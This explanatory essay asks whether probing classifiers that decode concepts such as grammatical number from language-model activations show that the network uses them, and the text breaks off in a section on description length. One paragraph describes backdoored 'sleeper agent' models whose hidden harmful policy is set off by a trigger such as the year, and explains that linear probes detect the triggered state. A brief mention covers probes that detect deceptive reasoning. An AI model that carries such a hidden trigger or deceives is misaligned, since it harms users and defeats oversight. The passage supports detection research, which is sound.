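# Does decoding a concept from a neural network's activations show that the network uses it?

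## What a probing classifier does and three conclusions drawn from it

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model trained to predict a property of an input from a larger neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes that input. The property may be grammatical (is the subject of this sentence singular or plural?), factual (is this statement true?) or behavioural (is this system about to do something harmful?). The activations come unlabelled, and a probe is a quick way to find out whether a pattern in them goes with a given property. Natural language processing researchers took up the method around 2015, and it has since become a routine tool for studying and monitoring language models.

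People disagree about what a high probe score shows. A probe that distinguishes singular from plural subjects with 98% accuracy has clearly found a difference in the network's activations. This accuracy does not by itself show that the network uses that difference, or that it represents grammatical number.

### Layers, positions and activations

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind modern language models. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The network looks up a list of numbers for the token at each position in the sequence, then revises these lists in a fixed series of stages called layers.

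A layer does two things. Its attention step moves information between positions, so that the list at one word can pick up something from another. The list for "bat", in Keller and Eisenmann's example, may start out with features of both the animal and the sport, and may lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text. A second step, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the list at each position separately. Both steps add their result to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this, leaving out a rescaling step, as

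h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h(ℓ) stands for the lists after layer ℓ. An *activation* is one such list: the numbers that the network computes at one layer and one position for one input. Many papers call it a "representation", but philosophers give that word a stronger sense, so "activation" is the safer term for the bare numbers.

The running example comes from BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google. They hid 15% of the tokens in a large body of text and trained the network to predict them from the words on both sides. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers, each of which outputs 768 numbers per position. It is tiny and old by current standards, which is part of its appeal, because researchers have already studied its internals many times.

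When BERT is given the sentence "the boy with the keys ____ the door", with a mask token in the gap, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The correct verb is "opens", because the subject is "boy". A network that matched the verb to the nearest noun, the plural "keys", would give "open" a higher probability than "opens". BERT passes if it gives "opens" the higher probability. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) tested BERT on this kind of agreement in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, using sentences from Wikipedia, and BERT does well.

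The example sentence has eight positions, not counting the marker tokens that BERT adds at the edges. Each position has a starting list and an output from each of the 12 layers, which makes 104 activations of 768 numbers each. A probe can test any one of them for information about whether the subject is singular.

### How researchers train and score a probe

Training needs a few thousand sentences and a label for each, here "singular" or "plural". The researcher runs every sentence through the network, picks one layer and one position, and stores the activation h found there. The network is frozen throughout, meaning that none of its own weights change. The commonest probe is linear, and for a two-way label it has the form

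p(singular | h) = σ(w·h + b)

The expression w·h is the sum of the 768 numbers in h, each multiplied by its own weight. The bias b is a number added to this sum, and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b, 769 numbers in all, so that the stored activations of singular sentences get probabilities near 1 and those of plural sentences get probabilities near 0. The usual penalty for each sentence is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gives to the correct label. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that this is a convex problem, so the fitting cannot get stuck at a solution worse than the best one. They compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, which take readings without changing it.

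A probe should be judged by its score on sentences that were not used to fit it. A linear probe with 768 weights and a bias term can separate any labelling of up to 769 activations, even a random one, unless the activations line up in a special way. A perfect score on a small training set is therefore not necessarily evidence that the activations encode the concept.

Two common measures of a probe's performance are accuracy and AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Accuracy is the share of held-out sentences that the probe labels correctly, usually with 0.5 as the cut-off between the two answers. It should be compared with a baseline, because if 70 of 100 test sentences have singular subjects, a probe that ignores its input and always answers "singular" is 70% accurate. AUROC avoids this problem. The curve plots the share of singular sentences that the probe correctly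 labels singular against the share of plural sentences that it wrongly labels singular, for every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen singular sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen plural one. The probe that always answers "singular" gets 0.5, the same as random guessing, and a probe that ranks every singular sentence above every plural one gets 1. A probe can have a high AUROC and poor accuracy if it ranks sentences well but its cut-off is badly placed.

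### The weight vector as a direction

An activation of 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and the weight vector w is an arrow in the same space. A two-dimensional example shows why the arrow's direction matters. If a probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, and the activation h is (1.5, 0.5), the sum w·h + b is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of about 0.88 for "singular". Moving h at right angles to w, say to (2.5, 2.5), leaves the sum at 5 − 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. Moving h from its original position directly against the arrow, to (−0.5, 1.5), lowers the sum to −3 and the probability to about 0.05.

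So a linear probe's output depends only on how far an activation lies along w. In this sense, a successful linear probe for number picks out a direction, called the *probe direction*. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) scale a number probe's weight vector to length 1 and use it as a coordinate axis in BERT's activation space.

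Lasri and colleagues trained one set of probes to detect grammatical number in BERT's representations of nouns and another set to detect it in verbs, and compared the directions the two sets found. In the first six layers the directions were roughly opposite, and in later layers they were mostly at right angles. The direction a probe finds for number in BERT therefore depends on which words it was trained on.

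### What the probe finds at the gap

The result at the position of "boy" is unsurprising, because the word itself is singular and a linear probe can read grammatical number from nouns almost perfectly at every layer, including the starting lists.

Before the first layer, the mask token has the same vector in every sentence, so it carries no information about whether the verb is singular or plural, and the probes of Lasri and colleagues found none. The amount they could decode then rose, and by the middle layers a linear probe at the masked position can remove nearly all the uncertainty about the verb's number. Lasri and colleagues conclude that the masked position acquires this information over the first seven layers.

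The probe scores don't show whether BERT uses the number information at the gap to choose "opens". BERT may well carry the subject's number to the gap and use it there, but the scores would be the same if attention routinely spread number across the whole sentence and BERT chose the verb by some other route. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), whom Lasri and colleagues cite, found that information about a word's number spreads to neighbouring words in BERT's upper layers. Lasri and colleagues therefore don't draw the stronger conclusion from their probe scores, and use other experiments to establish it.

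### Information, use and meaning

The tempting story runs together claims that need separate evidence. From a high score on subject number, people have drawn three conclusions:

1. The activations carry information about number.
2. The network uses number to choose the verb.
3. Number means something to the network.

The claim about information is a statistical one, that knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the subject's number. Claude Shannon's theory of communication provides a way to measure this reduction. A good score on held-out sentences directly supports the claim, although it can still be unclear whether the probe has found number itself or something correlated with it.

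The claim about use is causal. It means that if the activation had encoded "plural" instead, BERT would have been more likely to predict "open". The natural test is to change the activation in the middle of a run and see whether the predicted verb changes. A network cannot use information its activations lack, so Lasri and colleagues treat a probe's ability to extract a property as necessary for the network to use it, but not sufficient. One reason it is not sufficient, which Barez and colleagues mention, is that an activation may hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

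The claim about meaning is that the decoded information means something to the network itself. In a probing experiment, the researcher sorts the sentences and supplies the label "singular". A probe trained with the labels "A" and "B" would score just as well. Evidence that the network uses the information does not obviously establish meaning either. A thermostat uses temperature to switch a boiler on and off, but few people would infer that temperature means anything to the thermostat. Some theorists hold that meaning for a system depends on its internal causal structure, and that no outside reading of its states could establish it. Others think that meaning consists of nothing more than enough of the right sort of use.

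The sections that follow take information, use and meaning in turn, and then ask how the last two bear on each other.

Researchers have not always distinguished these conclusions. According to Belinkov's critical review, *Probing Classifiers* (2022), earlier researchers took good scores to show that the activations were of high quality, or that the information in them was "readable" or "extractable", often without defining these terms precisely. Some also drew conclusions about use. Belinkov reports that Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018) considered success with a complex probe risky evidence, because such a probe might infer features that the network never uses, and that linear probes were preferred because they were thought to reveal features the network does use. The worry about complex probes is sound, but the confidence in linear ones needs an argument, because a probe's simplicity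 does not establish that a later layer uses the same information. Belinkov concludes that early work largely assumed that networks use the information probes find.

### From word lists to current surveys

The first probing studies had a modest aim and hardly addressed whether networks use the information decoded from them. In *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn (2015) wanted a better way to compare word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that language software of the time assigned to words. Köhn trained linear classifiers to predict seven properties from a single word's embedding, including part of speech, tense and grammatical number, and compared the results with a baseline that always guessed the most common answer. The study covered seven languages, but Köhn could not test number in English because the English corpus lacked the labels.

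Alain and Bengio applied the idea to image recognition a year later and introduced the name "probes". Their labels were the categories that the network had learned to output. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the probes' error fell almost without interruption from 0.94 after the first block of layers to 0.31 after the sixteenth. For other labels, they proposed asking whether there is "any information about factor" such-and-such in a given part of the model, which concerns only whether the information is present. Many studies of language followed between 2016 and 2019, most of them on properties that nobody had trained the networks to report. Whether the network uses the property is a more pressing question in these cases, because an image classifier has to arrive at its output categories somehow, but BERT's training does not require it to use a linguist's labels.

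Researchers still use probing despite criticism of the method. Barez and colleagues count probes among the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what networks do by studying their internal workings. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of research on syntax in language models, treats probing as a separate category from behavioural and mechanistic methods. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), safety researchers have used probes to detect harmful content and deceptive reasoning.

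The same surveys repeat older criticisms of probing. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) name two main challenges: probing needs carefully chosen data for a well-defined concept, and it detects correlations rather than causes. They would use probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) similarly treats probing as a way to shortlist layers and components for later causal tests. Barez and colleagues go furthest. Their list of inappropriate uses includes claiming that "the model uses" a property when the evidence is a probe score, and their definition of mechanistic interpretability excludes studies that rely on probing alone. This exclusion is defensible, though odd given how popular probing is in the field.

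For some purposes, it does not matter whether the network uses the decoded information. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt, such as the year 2024, sets off a hidden harmful policy. Simple linear probes distinguished triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%, even though the examples used to build them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. A detector of this kind needs only information that is present and readable, so it can work on a signal that plays no part in causing the harm.

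## Shannon information and why it leaves meaning out

The claim that activations carry information about number can be made exact with a measure from telegraph and telephone engineering. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) set out to measure how much information a source of messages produces and how much of it survives a noisy line. Probing researchers use the same measure, treating the network as the line.

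### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone observes it. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Let N be the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, singular or plural. In a collection where half the subjects are singular, the entropy H(N) is 1 bit, the maximum for a label with two values. If 70% are singular, it falls to 0.88 bits, because "singular" is already a decent guess. If all are singular, the entropy is 0, because there is nothing to find out.

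Now suppose that someone looks at BERT's activation h at the gap in "the boy with the keys ____ the door". The conditional entropy H(N | h) is the uncertainty about N that remains, on average, after seeing the activation. Mutual information is the difference:

I(N; h) = H(N) − H(N | h)

If every activation in a balanced collection makes one of the two answers 90% likely, the remaining uncertainty, written H(0.1), is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. The activation has removed about 0.53 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty.

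These are averages, and a single activation can leave an observer less sure. If 90% of the subjects in a collection are singular, an ambiguous activation might make singular and plural equally likely, raising the uncertainty from 0.47 bits to 1. But Shannon proved that observing one quantity never raises the average uncertainty about another, and leaves it unchanged only if the two are statistically independent.

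### From accuracy to bits

Nobody can compute I(N; h) directly for a real network, because that would require knowing the true probability of "singular" given every possible activation. But a probe's accuracy gives a lower bound on it.

Shannon works through a similar case. A line carries 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones equally often, and 1 in 100 arrives wrong. The line transmits 919 bits a second. This is less than the 990 digits that arrive correctly because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong, and that uncertainty takes 81 bits off the original 1,000. If half the digits arrive wrong, the line transmits no information, because the receiver could guess the digits equally well by flipping a coin.

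For a probe, the true label plays the part of the digit sent and the probe's answer the digit received. With a balanced label and 90% accuracy, the argument goes as follows:

1. There are only two labels, so anyone who knows the probe's answer and whether it is wrong also knows the true label.
2. Given the answer, the uncertainty about the label is therefore the same as the uncertainty about whether the probe has made a mistake. Mistakes have probability 0.1, so this is at most H(0.1), or 0.47 bits.
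3. The answer therefore carries at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about number.
4. The probe computed its answer from the activation alone, so the activation carries at least 0.53 bits too.

This is a special case of Fano's inequality, which Venkataramanan (2015) proves in much the same way in *Data Processing, Fano's Inequality, Channel Coding Converse*. TU Berlin's *Fundamental Inequalities* gives a version for M labels with an extra term, the error probability times log(M − 1), for the uncertainty about which of the other labels is right. With two labels this term is zero.

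| Accuracy on a balanced two-way label | Information guaranteed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 98% | 0.86 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

The guarantee depends on how balanced the labels are. If 90% of the subjects are singular, a probe that always predicts "singular" is 90% accurate, but the label has only 0.47 bits of entropy, so the guarantee is 0.47 − 0.47 = 0 bits.

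The true figure can also be well above the guarantee. If the activations determine the answer for four sentences in five and are useless for the fifth, the best possible probe will be right 90% of the time, and the activations will carry 0.8 bits.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, calculate the bound from the probe's probabilities, which can make it tighter than using the probe's answers alone. They subtract the probe's average penalty on held-out data from the entropy of the label. The penalty is the same negative logarithm that researchers minimise in training. For English parts of speech, the labels had 3.61 bits of entropy and a probe on BERT's activations had an average penalty of 0.23 bits, so the activations carried at least about 3.4 bits of information about the labels. A lower penalty always brings the bound closer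 to the true value, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the highest-scoring probe available, however complex, although researchers commonly prefer simple ones.

### Why the measure ignores meaning

Shannon grants on the first page of his paper that messages often refer to things in the world, but he says the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". An engineer has to design a line before anyone knows what people will send over it, so the design depends on the possible messages and their probabilities, not on what any of them is about. Weaver adds in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* that a message full of meaning and a piece of pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information.

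Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, so renaming the outcomes does not change it. Suppose a researcher swaps the labels, marking every singular subject "plural" and every plural subject "singular". A probe trained on the original labels now scores 10% instead of 90%, but its answers still carry 0.53 bits of information about the labels, because an observer who knows about the swap can reverse them.

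Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare include a short proof that applying any one-to-one function to a variable leaves its mutual information with other variables unchanged. Scrambling the 768 numbers in a BERT activation vector with a reversible cipher would therefore lose no information about grammatical number, although a linear probe would probably fail on the result.

The researcher also chooses the labels. Belinkov lists the need to choose a property beforehand as one of the limitations of probing. A researcher could label sentences by whether the subject's first letter falls in the first half of the alphabet. The activation at "boy" carries information about that too, since the starting list there identifies the word. The mathematics doesn't distinguish a real category like grammatical number from an arbitrary one like the alphabet label.

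Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Shannon information and integrated information*, conclude that meaning has to come from the sender and receiver or from an outside observer who interprets the symbols. They support integrated information theory, which has its own, causal notion of information. Their description of Shannon's measure is right, but it doesn't imply that a network's states mean nothing. Mutual information isn't evidence either way, just as a letter's weight isn't evidence of whether the letter means anything.

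### What layers can and cannot do to information

Step 4 of the accuracy argument relied on a general theorem, the data-processing inequality. Suppose that Z depends on X only through Y, as when Z is the result of some computation on Y. Then

I(X; Y) ≥ I(X; Z)

In words, processing Y cannot increase the information about X. A transformer is a long chain of this kind, because each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone. If S is the input sentence and L₁, L₂ and so on stand for all the activations in each layer,

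I(N; S) ≥ I(N; L₁) ≥ I(N; L₂) ≥ …

No layer of BERT can hold more information about whether the subject is singular or plural than the input sentence does. In "the sheep ____ the door", the subject could be one sheep or several, and no computation inside BERT can determine which.

The inequality applies to a layer's activations taken together, so information can still increase at a single position. Attention can bring information from "boy" to a position that had none without adding to the total. This is consistent with what Lasri and colleagues found at the masked gap, where information about number rose from nothing over the first seven layers. A probe at a single position therefore measures how much information has reached that position.

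A layer need not lose information either. If it maps distinct inputs to distinct activations, someone could in principle recover the input from the activations, so the activations carry as much information as the input. Shannon makes the same point about distortion on a line, which a receiver can in principle undo if no two transmitted signals produce the same received signal.

### The case against the ideal probe

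Pimentel and colleagues turned this into a challenge to probing as a whole. They assume that BERT never produces the same activation for two different sentences, or for two positions in one sentence. They consider this a mild assumption. Sentences form a countable list, while activations lie in a continuous space, so an exact coincidence would be a freak event. If the assumption holds, BERT's activations carry exactly as much information about any property as the sentence itself:

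I(N; S) = I(N; BERT(S))

An ideal probe with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence "the boy with the keys ____ the door" from the activation at the gap. It could then work out for itself that the subject is singular. Its score would depend on how well English sentences determine whether their subjects are singular or plural, and it would be the same for any other network that gave different sentences different activations. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we can learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the activations. They call the search for syntax in BERT's activations "nonsensical" under this definition of probing.

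The logic is sound, but nobody has an ideal probe, and Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show how much that matters. They trained large multi-layer probes to label parts of speech in eleven languages, using a multilingual version of BERT. They trained similar probes on fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers whatever the context. They assume that BERT's activation identifies the word, so it must carry at least as much information about the part of speech as the fastText list does. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six of the eleven languages, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. They attribute this to the finite training data, from which the probes had not fully learned to read the activations.

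Even where BERT did better, the gain was small. For English parts of speech, it was 0.16 bits out of 3.61. Labelling grammatical relations, such as subject and object, depends more on context, and BERT's advantage there was at most 12% of the label's entropy.

So a real probe's score depends on both how much information is present and how hard it is to learn to extract it. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that future work should focus on the difficulty. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proposes a measure of information for a learner with limited data. Unlike with Shannon information, processing can increase the amount of information under this measure.

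### The 2025 injectivity proof

A function is injective if it never gives two inputs the same output. For BERT this was an assumption, but *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that in decoder-only transformers, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. Decoder-only transformers, which include the GPT and Llama families, read text from left to right and predict the next token.

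The proof uses the squared distance between the last-token activations of two different prompts. As a function of the model's weights, this distance is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. It is therefore either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can choose weights by hand that make the last position attend to the first token where the prompts differ. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have probability 0 of giving the two prompts the same last-token activation.

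Nikolaou and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot concentrate a spread-out distribution of weights onto a set with no volume. Because there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result covers every pair of them at once.

They also compared the activations of 100,000 prompts in trained models, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They then built an algorithm that recovers the prompt one token at a time from a layer's activations at all positions. It reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error.

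The theorem does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions. It also assumes numbers of unlimited precision, but computers round numbers. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) tested Llama-3 and Qwen models and found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a small number at 4 bits. The rounding doesn't seem to matter much in ordinary use.

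If this is right, we hardly need a probe to tell whether these models' activations carry information about a concept. The last-token activation carries all the information in the prompt about whether the subject is singular or plural, and also about whether the prompt has an even number of letters. The proof covers the random starting weights, so this also holds for an untrained network. Belinkov reviews experiments consistent with this, in which probes decoded a good deal from randomised versions of models.

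Nikolaou and colleagues regard injectivity as a sound foundation for probing, since a probe that fails cannot have failed because the information was missing. That is a fair point about failed probes, but injectivity also makes a successful probe less informative. If the activation carries information about everything in the prompt, finding one particular property there is unsurprising.

### Information without use

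A system can contain information that plays no part in what it does. In an example from Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, an observer can tell the time from the length or direction of a tree's shadow, although the shadow does not encode time for the tree. Their example is about meaning, but it also applies to use. Trees respond to daylight, but not through the shadows they cast.

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi also describe two units, A and B, that both receive input from a third unit, X. A and B are correlated and so carry information about each other, but neither affects the other. Suppose X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and A and B each copy it correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. A and B then agree 82% of the time, so their mutual information is 1 − H(0.18), or about 0.32 bits. Yet flipping A would leave B unchanged. Mutual information could not have revealed this because it is symmetric,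 meaning that A and B carry the same amount of information about each other.

BERT would contain the same pattern if attention copied the grammatical number of "boy" to both the gap and "door", but no later computation used the copy at "door".

Decodability alone therefore shows only that an activation carries information about a label. If a probe at the gap reaches 90% accuracy on a balanced label, then across sentences like the test sentences, the activation there reduces uncertainty about that label by at least 0.53 bits. We learn something about BERT from this result, because the mask token starts without that information and something must have carried it there. We would learn nothing new from the same score at "boy", where the input word already carries the information.

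## What a simple probe adds to bare information

If the activations carry nearly everything in the prompt, it isn't very interesting that they carry information about number. But how hard that information is to extract changes from layer to layer. A linear probe is sensitive to this difficulty because it can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a measure now usually called usable information.

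### Usable information

Their motivating case is an intercepted message in cipher. It carries as much Shannon information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, but it is close to worthless to anyone who can't decrypt it. Xu and colleagues therefore begin by naming the readers. They fix a family V of allowed predictors, such as all logistic probes on 768 numbers, and define

H_V(N) = the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can reach without seeing the activation

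H_V(N | h) = the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can reach when it sees the activation h

I_V(h → N) = H_V(N) − H_V(N | h)

Researchers already use this penalty to fit probes. Every family must include predictors that ignore the activation, so usable information is never negative. If the family V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

If the label is balanced, so that H_V(N) is 1 bit, and the best logistic probe has an average penalty of 0.2 bits, the usable information is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits. Pimentel and colleagues do the same subtraction, but only to get a lower bound on Shannon information. Xu and colleagues treat the result as an estimate of a quantity worth knowing in itself, which a linear probe measures well. Shannon information is hard to estimate from samples with hundreds of dimensions, but Xu and colleagues prove that for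 suitably limited linear predictors, the error in estimating usable information shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

Usable information can increase as a network computes, even though the data-processing inequality rules this out for Shannon information. Decrypting a message makes it more useful to a reader who couldn't have decrypted it, and a layer can likewise make information easier for a linear probe to extract.

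The figure can be interpreted only relative to a specified family of models, which is why *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes the measure as "observer-relative". The word "usable" is also easy to misread. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) presents usable information as a measure of what downstream models can exploit, but in a probing study the downstream model is the probe, not the network's own later layers.

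### Two bits and their difference

Let a be 1 if the subject of a sentence is plural and 0 if it is singular, and let b be the same for the noun nearest the verb. In "the boy with the keys ____ the door", a is 0 and b is 1. The property "a differs from b", called exclusive or (XOR), is true of exactly those sentences where matching the verb to the nearest noun gives the wrong answer. Suppose that the four combinations of a and b are equally common and that an activation consists of only a and b.

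| a | b | a differs from b | Rule: a + b > 0.5 | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | yes (wrong) | 1 | 0 |

The activation determines the property completely, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A logistic probe on a and b has the form σ(w₁a + w₂b + c), and it does best with w₁, w₂ and c all set to 0, which gives a probability of 0.5 every time. Raising w₁ slightly makes "yes" more likely in both cases where a is 1. "Yes" is right in one of them and wrong in the other, so the gain and the loss cancel. The same goes for w₂ and c. Because the fitting problem is convex, settings that no small change improves are the best overall. The average penalty is therefore 1 bit, and the usable information is 0.

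Yet a linear threshold can classify three of the four cases, as the fourth column shows. It can't classify all four. It outputs "yes" in the two middle rows only if w₁ + c and w₂ + c are both positive, which makes their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2c, positive too. It outputs "no" in the top row only if c is zero or negative. Subtracting c from the sum then leaves w₁ + w₂ + c positive, so the threshold wrongly outputs "yes" in the bottom row.

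The rule can be 75% accurate even though a logistic probe gets 0 bits of usable information. The rule's answers carry about 0.31 bits, because "no" is always right and "yes" is right two times in three. To extract those bits, a predictor would have to give "yes" a probability of 2/3 in three rows and 0 in the other. A logistic probe can't do this, because weights that favour "yes" in the middle rows make it most confident of "yes" in the bottom row, where "yes" is wrong. Usable information therefore depends on the exact family of predictors, and a probe's accuracy is not a reliable guide to it.

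Suppose we add a layer with one unit, of a kind standard in neural networks, that outputs a + b − 1 when this is positive and 0 otherwise. For these inputs, its output is the product ab. The property equals a + b − 2ab, so a linear probe with weights 1, 1 and −2 on a, b and the unit's output reads it perfectly, and usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit. The layer adds no Shannon information, but it computes the product, which the linear probe could not do.

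Something similar happened with a network trained on move records of the board game Othello. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recount that linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at classifying discs as black or white, but 99% accurate at classifying whether they belonged to the player about to move. A disc's colour depends on both whether it belongs to that player and whose turn it is, just as XOR depends on a and b. The early probes failed because they were trained to predict the wrong label, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that their failure left room for a sceptic to doubt that the network represented the board at all.

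### Does easy to read mean read?

The best argument from linear decodability to use goes like this:

1. Attention and MLP steps begin by multiplying activations by weight matrices, so each unit takes a weighted sum, just as a linear probe does. A linearly decodable property is one step away from use.
2. The property was harder to read in earlier layers or before training, so training built the computation that made it easy.
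3. Training favours computations that improve the network's predictions, and a property that nothing later reads cannot improve them.
4. Later layers therefore probably read it.

This is a decent argument, and much better than anything mutual information alone could support.

The claim about weight matrices is correct, apart from a rescaling step that many transformers apply first. But a researcher uses the labels to choose the best possible direction for the probe, while the network's own weights are already fixed. The probe doesn't test whether any weights in later layers line up with that direction, or whether the result reaches the output. The network can also use information nonlinearly. An MLP that receives a and b can compute their XOR and act on it, although a logistic probe on its input would find 0 bits about the XOR. So linear decodability isn't necessary for use either.

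The claim that training built the computation is something researchers can test, by comparing trained networks with random ones.

The third claim is the weak one, because training also produces by-products. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, gave Llama-2-13B statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", each with "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front. Linear probes on layer 14 could detect with perfect or near-perfect accuracy whether a statement had exactly one of two features, beginning with "Alice" and containing "not" (the XOR of the two). When Marks shuffled the network's weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but were no more accurate on the XOR than the 75% a simple threshold can reach. So training had made the XOR readable, although it has no apparent use.

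Readers of the post offered possible explanations. If the same attention heads carry both features, each may be encoded slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can pick up the difference. Or the network may compute many combinations early on, before it is clear which ones later layers will need. Nobody has settled the matter, and one reader who tried a similar test on another model got no higher than 75%. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy network in which a basic feature and an XOR were both linearly decodable, but the largest readout weight was 4 for the feature and about 13 for the XOR. Some linearly decodable features are therefore much harder to read out than others, and a family V that limits the size of the weights would separate them.

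Linear decodability shows that a later layer could pick up the property in one step. This makes it more reasonable to guess that the network uses the property, but it doesn't show that any layer does. It is easy to mistake this availability for use. Keller and Eisenmann describe linear probes that predict whether a statement is true, and that work best on the middle layers of small models such as Llama-3-8B. They conclude that the model "is determining the truth of a statement" by that stage, but their evidence shows only that true and false statements are easiest to separate there.

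### Control tasks

All of this assumes that the probe read the property from the activations rather than computing it. Hewitt and Liang devised a way to check this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model that reads each sentence in both directions, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech.

The control task assigns every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word appears. For example, "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. *Selectivity* is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

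| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real task, but it can memorise nearly anything. It often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe was more often right. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear probe detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them itself.

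Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe scored higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was lower on the first, 26.0 against 31.4. The probe may do well on the first layer partly because the word is easier to recognise there.

Pimentel and colleagues object that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, which makes the task unusually simple to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the control score measures the probe alone. That worry seems fair, since a probe can memorise a word's tag only if the activation identifies the word.

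A selective probe has not relied on memorised word labels, but it may have relied on something else. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that high selectivity shows that the activations genuinely encode the property. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, found that a probe on a single BERT activation could identify the next word in the sentence 62% of the time at layer 3. A probe might infer a word's grammatical label from its neighbours, and the control task would not reveal this.

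Researchers now design controls for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning lead to success when patched into another run. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

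### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its score. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In one version, she sends the first 0.1% of the labels without compression. Both of them train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on until Bob has all the labels. The total is

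L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation)

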